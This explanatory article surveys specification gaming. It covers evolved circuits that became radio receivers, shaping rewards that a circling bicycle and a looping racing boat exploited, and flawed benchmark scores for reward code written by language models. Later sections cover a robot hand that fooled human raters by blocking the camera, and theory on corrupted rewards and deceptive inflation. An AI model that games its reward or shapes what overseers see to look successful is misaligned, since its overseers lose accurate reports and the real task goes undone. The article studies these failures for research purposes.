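The 60-hertz limit was meant to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 hertz. So Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings.

In each test, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, and took 20 readings, one every tenth of a millisecond. The readings covered 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 oscillations at the target frequency.

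### High scores without oscillation

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator that came within 1 per cent of its target frequency and had an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved in physical hardware to reach their target frequencies.

Some other circuits had also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were not oscillating. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

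A radio receiver needs an aerial and, because the aerial's signal is so weak, an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks printed on the board served as the aerial. They led to a switch that was turned off, and a switch in that state on this board has an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms. The experimenters confirmed this sensitivity by reaching towards the non-oscillating circuits. A circuit's output voltage often rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

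Nobody had designed this arrangement. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, retold the experiment for an art journal, whose editors accidentally credited the researchers by changing a sentence to say that "we" had achieved the aerial and the high impedance. The journal later printed a correction crediting the circuits.

The reward for amplitude was meant to lead evolution towards oscillation, but it led just as well towards radio reception because it favoured amplifiers whatever they amplified. An amplifier connected to a long copper track will amplify any radio signals the track picks up. If one of those signals was fast enough and fairly steady, the frequency part of the formula added to the circuit's score.

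The short test also helped the receivers score well. A radio signal had to stay steady for only 2 milliseconds, and over that time its readings could look like an oscillator's. A longer test would probably have lowered the receivers' scores, since their frequency fluctuated and the formula penalised that. But setting up and testing a circuit took about 8 milliseconds, so even a one-second sample would have made each test more than 100 times as long.

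A longer test helps only if the score reflects the fault. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip, scoring circuits by how often their voltage rose past 2 volts in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score with a voltage that stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. Its frequency drifted by as much as 100 hertz when they kept sampling it. The test was 500 times longer than Layzell's, but it counted pulses without measuring the spacing between them.

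A longer test would not detect a receiver that had picked up a perfectly steady signal either. Detecting one would require blocking the radio waves and checking whether the output continued.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

In an earlier experiment, Layzell had tried to evolve a NOT gate, a circuit that gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. The computer applied 100 inputs in random order, half high and half low. It scored each circuit by adding up the output voltages for the low inputs and subtracting those for the high inputs. For about 2,000 generations no circuit worked consistently. Then one appeared that scored slightly above zero, and 50 generations later its descendants were almost perfect.

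When Layzell traced the wiring, he found that the circuit had no connection to the zero-volt line, which current needs as a return path. According to the diagram, it should not have worked. The current was returning through the 10-million-ohm resistance of the oscilloscope he had attached to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped. Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of the circuit worked when it included a resistance in place of the oscilloscope.

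The score came from a separate converter card in the computer. The oscilloscope was there for the experimenter, but because it was connected during the tests, it was electrically part of the circuits that evolution was selecting. Layzell could not have discovered the circuits' dependence on the oscilloscope by watching its screen more carefully, because it had to be connected for him to watch. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type did not reveal the dependence either, since the scores hardly changed.

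In a less straightforward case, some of the evolved oscillators ran well but stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits apparently responded to tiny disturbances that still got through.

When the experimenters loaded the same settings onto the board again, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, so it apparently did not depend on the iron the way the receivers depended on a signal from the computers. It failed if the computer set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that it needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one sequence of switching produced. Unplugging the iron presumably upset that condition. The evolutionary algorithm copied and altered lists of switch settings, but a list alone did not determine whether the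 circuit would run.

### Telling two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, had already shown that an evolved circuit could make extensive use of the physical properties of the material it was built on. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small logic cells that a computer can configure and connect. The circuit was confined to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits specified its configuration. It had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output steadily high for one and steadily low for the other.

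The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

He tested each candidate with five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument averaged the output voltage, and the score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. In earlier attempts he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. Those attempts failed because small improvements did not raise the score.

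Because the instrument's averaged readings differed slightly between the two tones, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small reward, and evolution could not progress beyond it. Thompson adjusted the formula so that copying scored zero.

The run took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit seemed perfect on the oscilloscope. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and he could disable all but 32 of the 100 without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit worse. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power wiring or electromagnetically.

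Logic cells are made of transistors, which can take voltages between those for logical 0 and 1. Chip designers follow rules that keep these intermediate voltages from affecting a circuit's behavior, but Thompson had not imposed them. According to Bird and Layzell, the circuit's timing relied on a subtle property of this kind, possibly stray capacitance, or charge stored where no capacitor was intended.

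The circuit also worked under some conditions that were absent during its evolution. Its output was correct and steady for every tone Thompson tried above 4.5 kilohertz or below 1.6 kilohertz. It was more sensitive to temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5°C of about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flick briefly to the wrong value for one of the tones.

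He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, although another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, evolution had restored perfect performance. Layzell later wrote that the circuit "failed to work" when moved. That is harsher than Thompson's figures suggest, but a circuit that makes occasional errors is not much use to an engineer.

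### A new sensor or an unreliable part

Bird and Layzell treat the radio as a discovery about how sensors can originate. In nature, sensors can evolve from parts that had other functions. The bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of a jaw, and before that they supported gills. Bird and Layzell argue that artificial evolution can repeat this kind of change only if it uses physical components in a real environment, and those components have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus. The programmer of a simulation has to decide in advance what each sensor can detect, so radio waves would have reached a simulated board only if someone had thought to include them.

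They knew of one earlier device that met their conditions. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths of greatest current. He rewarded the dish with more current when its output was what he wanted. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz one, although he had not built any part of it to respond to sound. Pask wanted a sound sensor, whereas Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a radio receiver he had no use for, because his system had the same freedom to recruit new sensors.

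The claim that only physical systems can do this is also not settled. Bird and colleagues describe it as undecided and controversial whether a purely computational process can produce new basic elements of this sort.

A practical drawback of such circuits is that they may work only where they evolved. This applies to Layzell's successful oscillators as well as to the receivers. Replacing the oscillators' transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Whitley and colleagues found the same problem on modern chips. When they moved their evolved oscillator to three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kilohertz. Their simple hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6 per cent of one another.

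Opinions differed on how much this mattered. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell recalled reacting to the radio with "a mixture of respect and humor". Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware, said some engineers accept any box that does the job, while others need to understand what is inside. He said his group could not really help the latter, because often "we don't know what's in there". Lohn had also seen researchers repair a faulty power wire and find that many of their most promising circuits no longer worked.

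Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. Layzell thought this was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits without restricting their design, but he worried that it would also stop evolution from finding useful physical effects. The plan covers only three conditions that Thompson knew could vary, so a radio receiver might still pass if all ten chips sat in the same room as the computer.

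## Rewards with guidance built in: a bicycle, a brick and a racing boat

The amplitude term that Layzell added to his oscillator score is what reinforcement learning researchers call a *shaping term*, an extra reward for progress that is meant to speed up learning. A shaping term also gives the learner a second way to earn reward, and sometimes the learner can keep collecting it without ever reaching the intended result.

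### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They traced this to their reward, since the learner gained reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

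Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets about 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and earns about 40 points, then loses none as it moves away again on the other half. Each lap is about 126 metres long, and riding straight at the goal for that distance would earn 126 points. But a bicycle that rides straight stops earning points when it reaches the goal, while one that circles earns about 40 points a lap for as long as it stays upright.

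A prize for reaching the goal does not necessarily stop a learner from going back and forth to collect points. In a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The learner loses 1 point for each move, except that the move into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal except the last, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. The 100 points remain available, so the learner always gains by making one more trip before it finishes, however large the prize is. Many learners give less weight to later rewards, and a big enough prize can then make finishing worth more than another trip, but the designer has to get its size right.

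### Charging for the way back

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999, which Klassen's lecture sets out. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, that is higher for more promising states. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its usual reward plus

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. When γ is 1, later rewards count in full, and *F* is the change in potential.

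On a trip from state A to B to C and back to A, the shaping rewards are then Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(A) − Φ(C). Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. The same is true for a loop of any length. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres.

| Part of the lap | Paid only for approaching | Paid the change in potential |
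|---|---|---|
| 40 metres closer | +40 | +40 |
| 40 metres farther away | 0 | −40 |
| Whole lap | +40 | 0 |

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's row of positions, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. A trip forward and back therefore loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

The learner still can't gain by circling when γ is below 1, although the shaping rewards around a single loop do not cancel exactly. Over *n* steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the terms in between cancel. The first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total approaches the same value for every ride from the same starting point. A bicycle that starts 500 metres from the goal gets 500 points in the long run, whether it rides to the goal, goes in circles or stands still.

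The proof uses the value of an action, which is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes that action now and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Adding *F* lowers the value of every action available in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*). The ranking of the actions stays the same, so the best policies do not change. Klassen notes that the same subtraction applies to any policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best without shaping therefore also falls 5 points short with shaping.

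Potential-based shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy under the original reward. If a robot's best policy under that reward is to press on a scale, it will still be the best policy after shaping.

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee faster learning either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. So the potential works as a first guess about which states are good. The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. A poor guess, such as straight-line distance in a building full of corridors, leaves the best policy unchanged, but the learner has to unlearn it.

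When γ is 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a single final state, from which no more reward is available. If a bicycle's attempt can end in either a fall or an arrival, the designer has to give both endings the same potential. Otherwise the bicycle can get more shaping reward by falling close to the goal.

Other kinds of shaping term can be harmless in a particular environment, but *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, explains that only potential-based terms are safe however the environment responds to an action.

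### A robot arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the arm could learn either to lift a brick or to stack one already in its gripper. It could not learn the whole task that way, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack. The researchers therefore added partial rewards and trained ten agents under each reward scheme.

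| Reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 1 when the bricks are stacked | No progress |
| Also 0.25 when the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, but very slowly |
| Also 0.125 when the fingers are around the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also smoothly rising rewards as the fingers approach the brick and the brick approaches its place | The full task |

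The experiment is strong evidence for shaping. The arm made no progress without it, but learned the task in under 10 million steps with the full set of shaping terms. That many steps would take 16 robots less than ten hours.

The reward terms were harder to get right than the table suggests. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe that reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. They present the case as a failure to specify the outcome of stacking and list what a fuller specification would need, such as the top face being above the bottom one. In Popov and colleagues' account, though, the mistake was in the reward for grasping, an intermediate step. Flipping a brick would not have earned the reward for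 stacking.

In another version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The final reward values illustrate how this can happen. With 100 steps left, holding the brick at 0.25 points a step earns 25 points, while stacking it at once earns about 100. If a failed attempt loses the brick for good, trying to stack earns more on average than holding only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and a beginner's chances are much lower. A potential-based term would have given points once for lifting the brick and taken points away for dropping it, so continuing to hold it would have earned nothing more.

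In a third, subtler failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes led the arm to learn a grip that was good for lifting the brick but unsuitable for stacking it. The designer had wrongly assumed that every grasp was progress.

Popov and colleagues also helped the arm without changing the reward. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so that some attempts began with the brick almost in place. The arm then learned from the stacking reward alone. All the agents succeeded within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Starting some attempts with the brick in the gripper had not been enough. This method avoids the mistakes of shaping, but it needs a person or a controller that can already stack bricks.

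### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how its researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a commercial boat-racing game, as part of an internal benchmark. The agent's reward came from the game's score. Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that these points would reflect how well a player was racing.

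The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players' and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The designer could make it potential-based by setting the potential to the number of targets currently knocked down. The boat would then gain a point for each target it hit and lose that point when the target reappeared, so circling would bring no net gain.

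Potential-based shaping would not have made the boat race, though, because it preserves the best policies under an underlying reward, and the boat had no underlying reward for finishing. The bicycle's designers had added a hint to a task, but the boat had only hints, so someone would still have had to write a reward for crossing the finish line.

OpenAI suggested learning from recordings of human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or adding a small amount of human feedback on the agent's races. It also suggested training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer their usual goal, but warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road is never very serious.

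### How people design rewards

These three cases are famous because the behavior looked absurd. A flawed reward that produces reasonable-looking behavior is harder to notice, and the best evidence on how common such rewards are comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues, and corresponded in detail with authors about ten of the papers.

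They applied eight checks, the first of which looks for shaping with no guarantee or persuasive argument that it is safe. Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping, and two more arguably did. One penalised changing lanes, even to move away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Others rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight at all times. Each is a habit of good drivers in ordinary traffic, but most have obvious exceptions.

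The second check tests whether the reward ranks two drives in the order people agree on. The third calculates how much risk the reward allows. For example, suppose a reward gives 10 points for a completed trip, minus 100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes on one trip in eleven averages exactly 0, the same as a parked car, and any safer car scores higher than a parked one. Most of the rewards in the survey failed the tests in these first three checks, and on some tests all of them failed.

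Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has written down the true objective of driving. They also warn that a shaping term can make learning faster while lowering the best performance the learner can reach, and that a designer looking at the learning curve would see only the faster learning.

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it does, then adjusting the reward and training again. Knox and colleagues found this practice throughout the driving research and treat it as a warning sign, because the designer fits the reward to one learning algorithm instead of making it measure how well the task is done. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues identified both this overfitting and invalid descriptions of the task as sources of bad rewards.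 Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the reward for outcomes separate from any shaping term, reporting both totals, and tuning only the shaping term to help the agent learn.

### Reward code written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this trial and error. In a system called Eureka, the model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy under each one and keeps the reward whose policy did best. The model then revises that reward, using statistics on how each of its terms changed during training. In one round on a task where a robot arm had to press a button, eight rewards produced policies with success rates ranging from zero to 89 per cent.

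Researchers from Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh compared six such methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). They report that rewards written this way typically far surpass those written by people. The methods performed about equally well, with the partial exception of REvolve, a 2025 method that keeps a population of competing rewards. When the researchers tested 30 refinements, including many of their own, only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights.

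So language models have made designed rewards much cheaper to produce and test, but someone still has to decide which reward is best. The usual rule is to look for the reward *R* that maximises

*E*[*F*(*A*(*R*))]

where *A*(*R*) is the policy that results from training on *R*, *F* is the score of that policy on the task, and *E* is the average over repeated training. The language model can put any terms it likes into *R*, because the system selects rewards only by the scores of the policies they produce. A flaw in *F* therefore affects the choice of reward in the same way that a flaw in *R* affects the choice of policy.

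The benchmark's own scores had such flaws. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable scores, one by hopping while facing backward and the other by rocking in place. Neither policy relied on a reward written by a language model, so at least part of the fault was in the benchmark.

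In another task, a robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Such force is hard to see on video. The two raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated fairly closely with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly for the assistive robot (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26).

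The study was small, and both raters were among the paper's authors, but the hand-written policies and the force measurement do not depend on their opinions. The researchers suspect that better methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behavior unless designers make natural behavior part of the objective.

### Why many robots learn from success or failure alone

By 2026 many robotics researchers were using the simplest reward available, 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained real robots at the company Physical Intelligence to install a screw, fasten a zip tie and plug in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The only reward was a human supervisor's label of success or failure for each attempt. After at most a few hours of practice, the success rate on a difficult version of the screw task rose from 20 to 65 per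 cent. On the hardest parts of the tasks, the robots worked up to three times as fast as before.

Popov and colleagues' arm had learned nothing from such a reward when it started from scratch. Xu and colleagues started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Such models learn from human demonstrations, often tens of thousands of hours of them. Since the robot could already install the screw in one attempt out of five, ten attempts would include at least one success about 89 per cent of the time. The demonstrations had largely solved the bootstrap problem before reinforcement learning began.

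Xu and colleagues also left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposed, with a penalty for straying far from them. They did this to make learning quick and stable. It probably also makes bizarre strategies less likely, since the robot only tries movements close to those people have shown it.

Shaping has practical drawbacks on a real robot. A simulator provides the position of every brick, but Popov and colleagues pointed out that a physical robot would need extra equipment to find it, and a reward based on distance to the brick would depend on that equipment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, that handwritten rewards based on distances or completed stages take considerable work and often have to be redesigned for a new task, which is a serious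 drawback for a robot meant to do many tasks.

The bicycle illustrates the strongest reason to reward only outcomes. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, explain that researchers rely on outcome rewards for both robots and language models to make sure that maximising the reward means completing the task. A robot rewarded only for installing a screw gets no reward for hovering near the hole.

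Rewarding only the outcome makes learning slow. The model Xu and colleagues used issues 50 actions per second, so a 20-second attempt contains 1,000 actions and ends in a single yes or no. The learner has to work out from many such verdicts which actions mattered. The verdict also doesn't reflect the route. A robot that scrapes the casing on its way to the hole receives the same 1 as a robot that doesn't, unless the supervisor counts scraping as failure.

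Tsao and colleagues tried to speed up learning while keeping the outcome reward. Their method compares past successes with past failures and adds a bonus for each combination of situation and action that was more common among the successes. The bonus is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, up to a limit. If a certain movement at a certain moment occurred in 30 per cent of successful attempts and 10 per cent of failed ones, its bonus is proportional to log 3, or about 1.1. If the percentages were reversed, the robot would receive an equal penalty.

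This bonus isn't potential-based, but Tsao and colleagues proved that, for any set of past attempts, a policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the original one. The proof assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A robot that has succeeded from a state once can then do so again, so it is safe to reward the robot for going there. Real robots don't meet this assumption exactly. In experiments, a vision-language-action model being fine-tuned learned about twice as fast with this method as with the success signal alone, and the method also sped up learning on physical robots.

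Wu and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate, from recent camera images, the probability that an attempt will succeed. They noticed that rewarding the robot with this probability at every step would repeat the mistake of rewarding an arm for holding a brick. An attempt that stays at a probability of 0.5 for 100 steps would collect 50 points, while one that finishes in 10 steps at 0.9 would collect only 9. They therefore subtracted 1 from the probability, so that the robot receives a penalty at each step equal to its estimated chance of failure. The slow attempt then scores −50 and the quick one −1.

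With this reward, and with the model retrained on new attempts as the robot improved, overall success on real tasks rose by 20 to 26 per cent over the robots' starting policies. Wu and colleagues present two theorems showing that, under ideal conditions, their training method recovers the true probability of success. The theorems do not show that the best policy stays the same under this reward, so the evidence on that point is experimental.

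Both methods derive their step-by-step rewards from labels of success and failure. If someone marks a failed attempt as a success, the error raises the reward for the movements that led up to the failure as well as the final reward.

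## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The robots that learned to install screws relied on a supervisor to judge whether each attempt succeeded. If a supervisor keeps making the same mistake, the learner can come to depend on that mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged it from video. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

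### Learning a reward from people's choices

The robot hand came from a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project on tasks that people can judge more easily than they can define. One such task was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward for it, and the robot flipped, but not elegantly. A person trained it to do a better backflip in under an hour by comparing video clips about 900 times.

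The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, far too long for anyone to score every moment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore used a *learned reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices and then supplies the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
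2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A person says which is better or that they are equally good. The system discards pairs that the person can't compare.
3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The third step needs a formula that links choices to rewards. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total predicted rewards over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

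exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95 per cent.

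With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a program that knew the true reward, it did slightly better than learning from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which amounts to reward shaping without anyone having designed it.

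People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the system used only comparisons from the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task, and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. A person who sees an endless rally can mark it down, so new comparisons can correct that kind of error, but they could not correct the robot hand because the people who saw its new clips thought it was grasping.

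### Two states, one picture

OpenAI gives no figures for how often the hand did this or how many people it misled. Nothing suggests that the policy had any notion of a camera or an audience. It moved the hand between the camera and the object because positions there had led to reward.

A small example shows why more feedback would not have helped. Suppose each attempt ends with the hand gripping a ball, hovering in front of it or staying far away. A grip is worth 2 to the person judging, and the other endings are worth 0. From the front camera, gripping and hovering produce the same picture, and the person is 90 per cent sure that this picture shows a grip. The picture is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to that person, whichever of the two actually happened. A side camera would show the gap between hand and ball. The formula gives these choices:

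| How often the person prefers | Front camera only | Front and side cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping to staying far away | 86% | 88% |
| Hovering to staying far away | 86% | 50% |
| Gripping to hovering | 50% | 88% |

Another million comparisons from the front camera would only make the estimates in the first column more precise. The reward model that best fits those comparisons gives gripping and hovering the same reward, 1.8. If the hand drops the ball on half its attempts to grip, trying to grip earns 0.9 on average while hovering earns 1.8 every time, so reinforcement learning will favour hovering.

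A more suspicious person would not solve the problem. Someone who had learned that the hand usually hovers might be only 10 per cent sure that a picture showed a real grip. The picture would then be worth 0.2, which would discourage real grips as much as hovering.

Giving the reward model more detailed observations would not help either. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the reward model receives the agent's own observations and actions, while the person sees only a clip. In a simulator, those observations can include exact positions, so a reward model might well be able to distinguish hovering from gripping. But it learns to reproduce the person's choices, and the person judges the two alike. The same would be true if a trained model judged the video instead of the person.

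OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Gripping and hovering are different states *w* that had produced the same observation *O*(*w*), and the lines made the observations differ. The lines fixed only this illusion, so a hand that touched the ball in the right place without holding it might still have passed.

Christiano and colleagues had already encountered a milder version of the problem. The standard rewards for their robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed that penalty because people cannot see torque in a video. This made the comparison between human feedback and the standard reward fairer, but it also meant that nobody was judging how much torque the robots used.

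### When the reward itself may be wrong

In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put such cases into a general model. Each state *s* has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward = *C*ₛ(true reward)

In most states *C*ₛ changes nothing. In a corrupt state it might turn a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1, as the front camera did for hovering. The model covers sensor faults, badly chosen rewards and agents that seize control of their own reward signal. It measures an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start.

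The first result is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

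They then made the problem easier by assuming that only a limited number of states could be corrupt, that high true rewards were common, and that the agent could reach any state and stay there. Even so, they constructed cases where an agent did almost as badly as possible, whether it maximised its observed reward or, more carefully, treated that reward only as evidence about the true one. The more careful agent could not find out which states were corrupt, because it learned about a state's reward only while it was in that state.

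Richer feedback can remove this difficulty. For example, there may be two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 if the second state is corrupt, or both 1 if the first is. If the learner can also observe each state's reward from the other state, and it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second from both, then the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

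More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn each state's true reward by observing it from more than 2*q* different states, because most of the observations will be right. It can also learn the reward by observing it from one state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory. In either case, the careful agent's average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

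The majority rule depends on the observations not sharing an error. A thousand people watching the front camera would all make the same mistake about the hovering hand, so together they are no more reliable than one observer. Everitt and colleagues note that their assumptions suit faulty sensors better than people who misjudge systematically.

When extra feedback is unavailable, they suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among states with high observed reward instead of choosing the one with the highest. They tested it on a grid where several good squares had a reward of 0.9 and one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learner averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward. Quantilising agents averaged about the same observed reward but 0.67 to 0.77 in true reward. This works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt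 ones. It might not have helped the robot hand, since there are probably more positions where a hand seems to hold a ball than where it does.

### What a person believes happened

Everitt and colleagues allowed the reward to be wrong for any reason. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the case where it is wrong because a person sees only part of what happened. They assume that the person sees *O*(*w*), forms a belief about what took place, and judges by the average value under that belief:

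apparent value of *w* = sum over all *w*′ of *B*(*w*′ | *O*(*w*)) × *G*(*w*′)

Here *G* is the true value and *B* is the probability the person gives to *w*′ after seeing the observation. This calculation gave the front camera's picture its value of 1.8. Ordinary learning from comparisons maximises the apparent value, which in the example is 1.8 too high for hovering and 0.2 too low for a real grip.

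Lang and colleagues proved that such errors distort behaviour in two ways. *Deceptive inflation* means looking better by increasing how much the person overestimates the result. *Overjustification* means reducing the person's underestimates at the expense of true value. A policy learned from comparisons must show at least one of these distortions relative to the truly best policy if each state always gives the same observation, the learned policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the person.

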